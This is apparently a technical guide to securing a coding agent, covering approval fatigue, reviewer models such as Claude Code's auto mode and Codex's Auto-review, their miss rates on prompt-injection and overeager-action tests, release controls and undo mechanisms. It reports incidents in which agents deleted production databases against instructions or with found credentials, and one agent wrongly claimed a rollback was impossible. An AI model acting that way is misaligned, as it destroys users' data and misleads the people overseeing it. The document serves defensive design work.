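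Many servers also stop working or disappear. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan of the public internet were gone three days later. Of the 414 servers Padilla tested more closely, 91.8% had no OAuth authentication. Some may be public on purpose, but these figures don't suggest that operators review their servers carefully.

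Agent products usually don't ask for new approval when a tool changes. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) describe an update to a tool that runs commands. The old version accepted a command and a time limit, and the new one also let the agent choose which shell would run the command. Every old call still worked, so the update looked compatible, but a safety rule written for one shell may not work for another. They examined eight products that connect agents to tools or scan those tools for problems. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine required new approval when a tool began to accept a wider range of inputs.

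Asking for approval again after every change is safe but tedious. Ameur and colleagues compared several rules on 604 releases of 39 servers, published over 21 months. Requiring approval for any change to a tool's definition would have produced 2,004 requests. Checking only the inputs would have reduced this to 1,197, and their own method, which requires approval only when a change might give the agent more power, to 645. They acknowledge that even 645 requests may lead people to approve without reading. A shop with one remote server can probably handle the requests from the strictest rule.

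None of these rules detects a server whose behaviour changes while its definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to 16 servers and found that the responses of seven tools drifted from the originals, although every server reported the same version number throughout. A server's behaviour can therefore change without a new version number. Such drift isn't necessarily suspicious, since one of the seven tools reported current conditions, which are supposed to change.

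The bug-fixing agent doesn't need a remote tool server. If the developers later want one, perhaps to look up a payment company's documentation, they should first try it with invented data, as Anthropic advises for servers it hasn't reviewed. They can record the server's address and tool definitions and have the harness block the server if either changes. The harness should also scan each result for planted instructions before the model reads it. A scan will miss some, but checking the logs afterwards is worse, because a leak caused by planted instructions is logged as a successful, authorised call.

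## Deciding who approves actions outside the sandbox

The bug-fixing agent can edit and test code inside its virtual machine without anyone's approval, but some fixes need access to something outside it, such as a package that isn't on the approved list or documentation from a website that the proxy blocks. The shop can have a developer decide on each request, or it can use a reviewer model, a separate model that approves or refuses the actions an agent proposes. It can also set the harness to run every request or to refuse every request.

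### How people respond to approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. The gap suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single command, though it probably overstates the difference in care, because users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

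Engineers use "approval fatigue" to mean that people pay less attention to prompts as they pile up. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

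Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more problems and face more prompts.

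Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had the same kind of Python rule. One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

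*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information, often because it showed a command but not its effects.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to compare people with its reviewer model. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved.

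The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The reviewer model, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, only six more than the model alone.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed the same. Some of the decline may be a selection effect, since testers who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth.

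The 13.6% figure is probably lower than a careful developer would score on their own project. The testers had no work of their own at stake, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could be harmed. Anthropic also makes the product that won, and it doesn't report how many of the testers' harmless commands the model would have blocked. But the gap is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

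People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Their job was easier than that of a developer who sees one dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones, because they had few prompts to answer, each in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of the actions.

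In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants still blocked only 53.9% of those seven. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Most chose "ask" for nearly everything, and the group blocked only about 40%.

Sending more decisions to a person can therefore reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that the safest policy is to request approval for fewer actions than possible. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not tests on people, but it is consistent with the testers' decline over a session.

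### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a reviewer model replaces most approval prompts. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor have started in auto mode by default on every plan. A company or user can still choose a different starting mode.

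The harness applies the user's permission rules first, but it ignores allow rules broad enough to run any code, such as the one for Python. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens next:

1. Tools that only read or search run without review.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because developers can inspect and reverse them with Git.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer model, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.
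4. The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, it considers the same action again and reasons through it before giving a final answer.
5. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the refusal.

After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if it is running unattended.

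The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removes the results because they may contain planted instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

Without the missing text, the reviewer can't check some details. If the agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up. Anthropic tried including the text, but the reviewer then got worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few specific facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

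By default, the reviewer treats only the repository the agent is working in as trusted, and anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision.

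### How Codex's Auto-review decides

Codex relies more on its sandbox and runs any action the sandbox permits without review. To do something outside the sandbox, such as reach a blocked website or edit a file elsewhere, the agent has to ask, and Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, this changes only who answers the request, and the sandbox stays as strict as before.

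This reviewer gets more context than Anthropic's. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their results, and the exact request, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, but rarely does. The extra context makes it easier to tell what a command would affect, but exposes the reviewer to any instructions an attacker has planted in the tool results.

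After a refusal, the agent must find a safer approach or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve the exact action for one retry. The reviewer still checks the retry, and can refuse again if the company's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the process with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. A person would therefore have been interrupted three times instead of 720. The proportions depend on the work and the sandbox's settings, but the sandbox removes much of the need for approval. Anthropic's sandbox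 similarly cut permission prompts by 84%.

OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox if the reviewer gets too many routine requests. A team might make one more folder writable or allow one exact test command. This is better than having a model approve the same harmless request repeatedly, since each review adds a delay and another chance of error.

### What the companies' tests found

Anthropic published its first results in March 2026. On 52 real overeager actions by Claude, the reviewer's quick first answer missed 6.6%, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. With the second, slower answer, it missed 17% of the overeager actions but blocked only 0.4% of ordinary ones. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

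In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request, and the reviewer might treat this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

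Later, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, and Apollo then tested it again with other attacks that Anthropic had not received. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The reviewer caught about half of the unfamiliar attacks it had previously missed, but began to miss about 2% of those it had previously caught.

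OpenAI reports recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer refuses. On synthetic tests, Auto-review's recall was 90.3% for overeager actions and 99.3% for prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues also counted injections that deleted or altered data, recall on prompt injections fell to 90.2%. They say that the reviewer mostly let these through because they weren't serious enough, though a shop that keeps its orders in a database might consider such damage serious.

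Recall was 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, but this test counts a whole session as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it. A reviewer could therefore get credit for catching a session even if it would allow the most harmful action.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and the company made 720 attempts against each model in July 2026. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer, so this result is little evidence of the reviewer's effect. The effect is easier to detect in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. However, full access also removes the sandbox, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

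Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Why AmPermBench found an 81% miss rate

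The first independent test of auto mode produced a much worse result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, introduced a benchmark called AmPermBench. Its 128 requests cover four kinds of operations work: cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, deleting stored files and deleting branches. Many are deliberately ambiguous. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets when some of the matching jobs belong to other people.

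The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected a target outside the permitted set, and auto mode let 115 of those 142 through (81.0%). Claude Opus judged which actions were out of bounds, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that nobody reviewed. Auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project, and the benchmark kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list directly. There were 93 such edits, and 51 were forbidden. The reviewer checked the other 91 forbidden actions and missed 64 (70.3%). It also blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions it reviewed.

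AmPermBench's tasks were also harder, because they put permitted and forbidden targets with similar names side by side, which is much more confusing than most of a developer's daily work. It also defines danger more broadly. AmPermBench counts any action on a target outside the permitted set as dangerous, however small the harm, while Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards.

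For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks in November 2026 on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. The reviewers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively. The main reason is probably that the rules were unstated, since 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose, and the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. A human reviewer with the same information would also have had to guess.

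Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request, naming the permitted environment, owner and part of the system. On the same recorded actions, the miss rate fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex. The reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with these statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The statements were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, but a busy developer's instructions won't always be.

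Using a more capable model as the reviewer did not make up for an unclear request. Codex's reviewer missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions with a more capable model, compared with 77 with the usual model in the same test. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's reviewer missed 1 of 24 out-of-scope actions instead of 10, but it also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23. The drop in misses doesn't show better judgment, because Opus refused to answer whenever the product prompted it to reason about a case, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

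Some errors remained even when the scope was clear. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. Codex could fix this by enforcing clear limits regardless of risk.

The bug-fixing agent's standing instructions should therefore state its scope, for example that it may change only code related to the current bug and delete only branches and files it created during the task. The agent and the reviewer would both receive these instructions.

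### How many dangerous requests get through

OpenAI's 720 requests make it easier to compare these rates. Suppose that 1% of the requests are dangerous, which is 7.2 on average. Multiplying 7.2 by the miss rate gives the number that would get through:

| Who reviews, and the test the rate comes from | Miss rate | Dangerous requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | 0.4 |
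| Auto mode, Apollo's attacks after the improvements | 7% | 0.5 |
| Auto-review, synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | 0.7 |
| Auto mode, the commands given to the paid testers | 11% | 0.8 |
| Auto mode, real overeager actions | 17% | 1.2 |
| Auto mode, the AmPermBench actions it reviewed | 70.3% | 5.1 |
| The paid testers | 86.4% | 6.2 |
| Auto-review, AmPermBench tasks in November 2026 | 93% | 6.7 |
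| Nobody, with every request allowed | 100% | 7.2 |

Using AmPermBench's overall rate of 81% would give 5.8, but that rate includes file edits that never reached the reviewer, and the reviewer would see all 720 requests here. The 1% is also an assumption. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, every number in the last column would be a tenth as large.

The table shows that the type of request can matter more than the choice of reviewer. Auto mode would approve fewer than one of the 7.2 if they were obvious attempts to steal data, but about five if they were ambiguous requests to delete things. The table can't be used to rank the reviewers, because each rate comes from a different set of actions.

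Wrongly blocked requests matter as well. About 713 of the 720 requests are safe. At its false-positive rate on ordinary work, auto mode would block about three of them, and the agent can usually work around those blocks. At its false-positive rate on AmPermBench, it would block about 227, and many developers would switch it off.

### Decisions to leave to a person

A reviewer model is better than a tired person at judging a long series of routine commands. A person is more useful for rare decisions with serious consequences, especially when the answer depends on something nobody has written down. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Developers seem to want this too. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause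 when instructions were ambiguous.

Some requests shouldn't go to anyone. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of administrator rights. A deny rule can enforce such decisions every time, while a prompt gives a tired person the chance to approve by mistake. The shop could divide its requests like this:

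| Request | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit and test code in the virtual machine | Nobody; the harness allows it | A mistake spoils only a copy |
| Query the real customer database | Nobody; the harness refuses | Fixing bugs doesn't require it |
| Reach an unfamiliar website overnight | Nobody; the proxy refuses | A developer can add the site in the morning |
| Run a routine command outside the sandbox on a developer's laptop | A reviewer model | Such requests are frequent and mostly harmless |
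| Install a package that isn't on the approved list | A developer, after a reviewer model has screened it | The package may end up on the live site |
| Change how the shop takes payments | A developer, who approves the plan first | A mistake could affect every order |

If the agent needs a new package at two in the morning, the harness blocks the installation, and the agent records the request and moves on to another bug. This delays one fix by a few hours. The developers may be able to stop requiring approval for some of these requests once the agent has a good record.

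### How to present a decision

Asking a person to approve a whole plan interrupts them less than asking about each command, and people seem to give plans more thought. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Devin, a coding agent, as a product that already works this way. It also finds that most approval prompts in current products are a single line showing a raw command.

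Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, so the harness still has to check each action. If the plan names the files, branches and services the agent will change, the developer who approves it also approves that scope, and the reviewer model can check actions against it for the rest of the task.

Someone who has to judge a single command may not be able to do so from its text alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command meant to remove old build files and then rebuild a project. In one project it deletes only files that the build can recreate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history because the build script defines the "clean" step differently.

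The CAPER system runs each command in a container with no network access and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which addresses it tries to contact. A reviewer model gets a short report of these effects. If the model approves them, the container keeps the changes. If it refuses, the system restores the earlier state. On a benchmark of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with CAPER, compared with at least 14.8% for each of the six other systems tested. On tasks that hid the harm inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm with CAPER, compared with at least 35.3% for the others. CAPER blocked only 1% of harmless versions of those tasks.

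A trial run can't cover actions such as sending an email, and CAPER can undo only what happens inside its container. But the shop could easily do a trial run of a new package, and a developer could use the same report that CAPER gives its model.

An action can also be harmful because of earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the full invoices.

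They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe:

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
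| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of the last prompt over the full log could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

Better prompts also take longer to read. A person would need more than six and a half hours to go through OpenAI's 720 requests at 33.2 seconds each, but less than two minutes for the three that reached the user. Better prompts are therefore practical only if the sandbox, the rules and the reviewer model have already handled nearly all the requests.

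For a new package, the shop's prompt could contain:

- **The task:** fix the discount-code bug without adding any outside services.
- **The request:** install version 2.1 of a package for handling dates.
- **The trial run:** the package added 14 files and tried to contact one outside address, which the proxy blocked.
- **If refused:** the agent will write the date check itself.

The third line should make a developer suspicious, because a package for handling dates has no obvious reason to make a network connection. The harness should write that line from its own records, since the agent might leave the connection out.

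The developer also needs separate ways to reject one action and to reject a whole approach, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. A developer who refuses one package might accept a different one or might want no new packages at all. With only a single "deny" button, the agent has to guess which.

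## Accepting the agent's work and keeping it reversible

A sandbox protects the shop only while the agent's work stays inside it. When the agent finishes the discount-code fix, a developer merges it into the main branch and a build server turns the code into a working website. The fix then runs with access to every customer's order, which the agent itself never had.

An agent's files can do harm before anyone merges them, because editors, test programs and Git read settings and scripts from a project's folder. Security researchers found in 2026 that trusted software outside the sandbox sometimes acted on files that coding agents had written inside it. The remedy is to treat everything the agent produces as untrusted input. Anthropic similarly advises that, until a user has agreed to trust a project, software should treat opening it or loading its settings like a request from the internet.

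### Releasing code from the sandbox

The shop's agent can push only to branches whose names begin with "agent/", so its work starts out separate from the live code. The agent then opens a draft pull request, which nobody can merge until someone marks it as ready.

A test server should next copy the branch into a clean environment and run the tests again. A pass on the agent's machine is weak evidence, because the agent may have installed an extra package there or edited a test until it passed. The server should run the tests from the main branch as well as any the agent has added. Because the server runs untrusted code, it needs its own sandbox and shouldn't hold the credentials for deploying the site.

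Some files need extra protection because they determine what other software will run. They include the settings for the build and test servers, the deployment settings, the list of packages, the editor settings and the agent's own instructions. The sandbox already stops the agent from changing some of these files, but a second check at release still works if the sandbox has a gap. The shop can have the repository reject any change to them unless a named developer approves it.

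A developer then reviews the fix. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that code is notoriously difficult to understand, and argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the action itself. For this bug, the developer can open a test copy of the shop and try to use a discount code twice. That would show whether the fix works, but not whether it also weakens the login page, so someone still has to read the code. Small changes are much easier to read. A fix for discount codes should affect only a few files, and if it also changes how customers log in, the developer can reject it and ask for a narrower one.

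GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents on chores such as correcting documentation, go further and let only stated kinds of output leave. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent can read from GitHub but can't change anything there. It can only add proposed changes to a queue. After the agent exits, other software filters the queue in three ways:

- **By kind:** the workflow's author might permit comments and pull requests but nothing else.
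- **By number:** a run might create at most three pull requests.
- **By content:** the software removes secrets and unwanted material such as web addresses.

Another job looks for planted instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code, as GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains. A separate job with its own permissions then makes the remaining changes. The filters run after the agent has stopped, so it can't respond to a refusal by trying different wording.

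A permitted kind of output can still carry private data. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes a weakness that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. The workflow in Noma's demonstration could read strangers' bug reports, access private repositories and post public comments, a combination known as the lethal trifecta. The main remedy is to limit what such an agent can read, since a filter can't reliably recognise every private fact in a comment.

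The shop can restrict the agent's output more tightly than GitHub's example does, by accepting at most one draft pull request per bug, with changes only to source code and tests. Everything else is deleted with the virtual machine.

### Ways to undo a change

Reviewers will miss some errors, so the shop also needs ways to reverse a change or limit its effects:

| Pattern | How it works | Main weakness |
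|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Save a copy of the data before changing it | Restoring it loses anything added since |
| Soft deletion | Hide the data at once but erase it days later | Another route may still erase it immediately |
| Dry run | List what a command would change without changing it | Not every service offers one |
| Staging copy | Try the change on a separate copy of the system | The copy may differ from the live system |
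| Transaction | Group database changes so that all of them take effect or none do | It can't reverse changes once they are final |
| Delay | Hold an irreversible step so that someone can cancel it | It helps only if somebody checks |
| Cap | Stop when spending or the number of changed rows reaches a limit | Damage below the limit still happens |

These patterns work best together. Suppose the discount-code bug left 40 orders with the wrong total, and the agent writes a script to correct them. The agent can't reach the real orders, so a developer runs the script, first on a staging copy and then as a dry run on the live database, which should list the 40 orders. The developer then does the real run inside a transaction with a cap of 50 rows.

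If the agent forgot to specify which orders to correct, the script would try to change all 60,000. The program running it would cancel the transaction for exceeding the cap of 50, leaving every order unchanged. The cap wouldn't help if the script chose 40 wrong orders. The developer might notice them in the dry run, and if not, could restore their totals from a snapshot.

### Two deleted production databases

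In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted the app's live production database. According to the engineer Vanlightly, Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to touch anything. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the live data while doing development work.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The Stack quotes Replit documentation stating that a rollback includes database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got the data back, writing in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". Developers should write down and rehearse their recovery steps in advance, and not rely on an agent's account of what is recoverable.

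Fortune (2025) lists three changes that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation would have helped most, because the agent would have deleted only development data. The planning mode lets users enforce a freeze like the one Lemkin could only request.

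A similar deletion in 2026 took longer to repair. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. It found an access token for Railway, the company's hosting provider, on the user's computer and used it to delete the volume (a unit of storage) that held the production database.

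PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab explains that the agent's token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project or environment. Because the same token worked on both staging and production, having a separate staging environment didn't protect PocketOS's live data.

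Soft deletion failed because it didn't cover deletions through Railway's API, which programs use. Those took effect immediately, while users who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to change their minds. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee confirmed that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

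PocketOS had kept its backups in the volume that the agent deleted. Crane writes that the newest backup the company could recover was three months old, and that after 30 hours Railway still hadn't said whether it could retrieve the data. Railway had its own disaster backups at another site, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its interface. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

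Railway (2026) now delays volume deletions made through the API by 48 hours too, and it delays deleting the backups. With that delay, PocketOS could probably have undone the deletion the same afternoon, though a token limited to staging would have prevented it.

An undo feature needs testing before anyone depends on it. A Railway customer deleted a development database by mistake and reattached the volume within the 48 hours, but still couldn't open the data, according to the July 2026 support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. The shop can test its own recovery by deleting a copy of its database and timing how long a developer takes to restore it. The test is worth the trouble because agents continue to cause data losses. Tom's Hardware covered another in October, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

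### Systems with built-in undo

*GoEX*, from 2024, was an early attempt to build undo into the software that runs an agent's actions. The agent acts first, then a person decides whether to keep the result or reverse it. Patil and colleagues offer two methods for databases. In one, a language model writes a second command that reverses the first, and *GoEX* tests the pair on a small imitation database. Other users can keep working in the meantime, but the reversal may be wrong. The other method holds a transaction open until the person decides. This guarantees the person can cancel the change, but it is slower, and other users may have to wait.

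*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) requires reversibility from agents that repair faults in cloud services. It pairs every action with a way to undo it and refuses actions that have none. It can also replace a destructive action with a reversible one, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. The repair agent works in transactions of at most 20 commands, and no other agent can change the system during a transaction.

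*STRATUS* measures the severity of a fault, *µ*, before and after each transaction:

*µ* = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set how much each kind of problem counts. *STRATUS* keeps the changes only if *µ* is no higher than before. Otherwise it reverses them, starting with the most recent. In one example, severity rises from 15 to 30 after the agent installs a faulty software version. *STRATUS* then undoes the transaction, which brings severity back to 15.

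Undoing failed repairs made the agent much better at fixing faults. *STRATUS* with GPT-4o solved 9 of 13 repair problems. A version that retried without undoing its failed attempts solved 3, and a version that made only one attempt solved 2. Failed repairs tend to make a system harder to fix, so it helps to start again from the original fault. GPT-4o is now an old model and 13 problems is a small sample, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. On a second benchmark, *STRATUS* solved 9 of 18 problems, but it relied heavily on restarting failed components. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this worked because the benchmark's faults disappeared after a restart, which many real faults wouldn't.

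The safety guarantee covers only the system's condition between transactions, so a shop's customers could still suffer the worse fault until *STRATUS* reversed it. The severity score, *µ*, doesn't count lost or leaked data, so an agent could publish the customer list without raising it. The guarantee also assumes that each undo restores the earlier state exactly, which Chen and colleagues say is still difficult when an action affects outside systems.

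A rollback can fail to restore everything an agent needs. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five systems that save an agent's state at checkpoints and return to it after a failure. In 67.2% of 1,735 runs, the checkpoint left out something inside the agent's system that mattered later. Some systems restore an agent's files but not its full conversation, or the reverse. Suppose the shop's agent fixes the bug and records that the tests passed. If a developer then restores only the old files, the agent will have a record of passing tests for code that is broken again.

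This problem didn't occur with E2B, which saves a sandbox's files and memory together. The shop should therefore take snapshots of its whole virtual machine. *AgentRewind* (2026) similarly restores the agent's context and its environment together, but keeps a memory of the failed attempts so that the agent can learn from them.

Restoring even a complete snapshot doesn't undo what the agent did outside it. An agent that pays a bill and then returns to an earlier checkpoint has no record of the payment and may pay again. Recording the payment first doesn't solve this, because a crash before the payment goes through would leave a record of a payment that never happened.

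*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a common version of this problem, in which a service carries out a request but the connection drops before it can confirm. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed about 79% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. With a harness that simply repeated failed calls, the models recovered from a lost confirmation in only 21% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Of all these trials, 58% ended with a duplicated action, such as a second charge.

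The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise and ignore repeated requests. Adding keys raised recovery to only 33%, because just three of the 12 tasks used services that checked them. When Sah and colleagues made every service check the keys, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates stopped. The test had only 12 tasks, but the difference suggests the services' design matters more here than the agent's skill. If a service doesn't check keys, the harness should find out whether the first request succeeded before retrying.

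Keys don't help when a service fails halfway through an operation. On four such tasks, the agents never recovered by repeating the call, with or without keys. When they checked the service's state first, they recovered 26% of the time. The other attempts failed partly because the agents had no permitted way to repair the half-finished work, even when they could see it.

Some systems handle actions that have already taken effect elsewhere through compensation, which means taking a second action to counteract the first, such as cancelling a booking. The idea comes from database research in the 1980s. Planarian, a system described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), takes snapshots of local files and records a compensating action for each remote change. It can counteract a remote change only if the compensating action exists and succeeds. Developers should preferably write these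 actions in advance, since *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a language model may get them wrong.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### What nobody can undo

Developers can change passwords and keys after a leak, but they can't make a leaked customer list private again. The shop can send a correction to an email, but customers may already have acted on the first message. A refund returns a customer's money but doesn't reverse the fee their bank charged because the original payment emptied their account.

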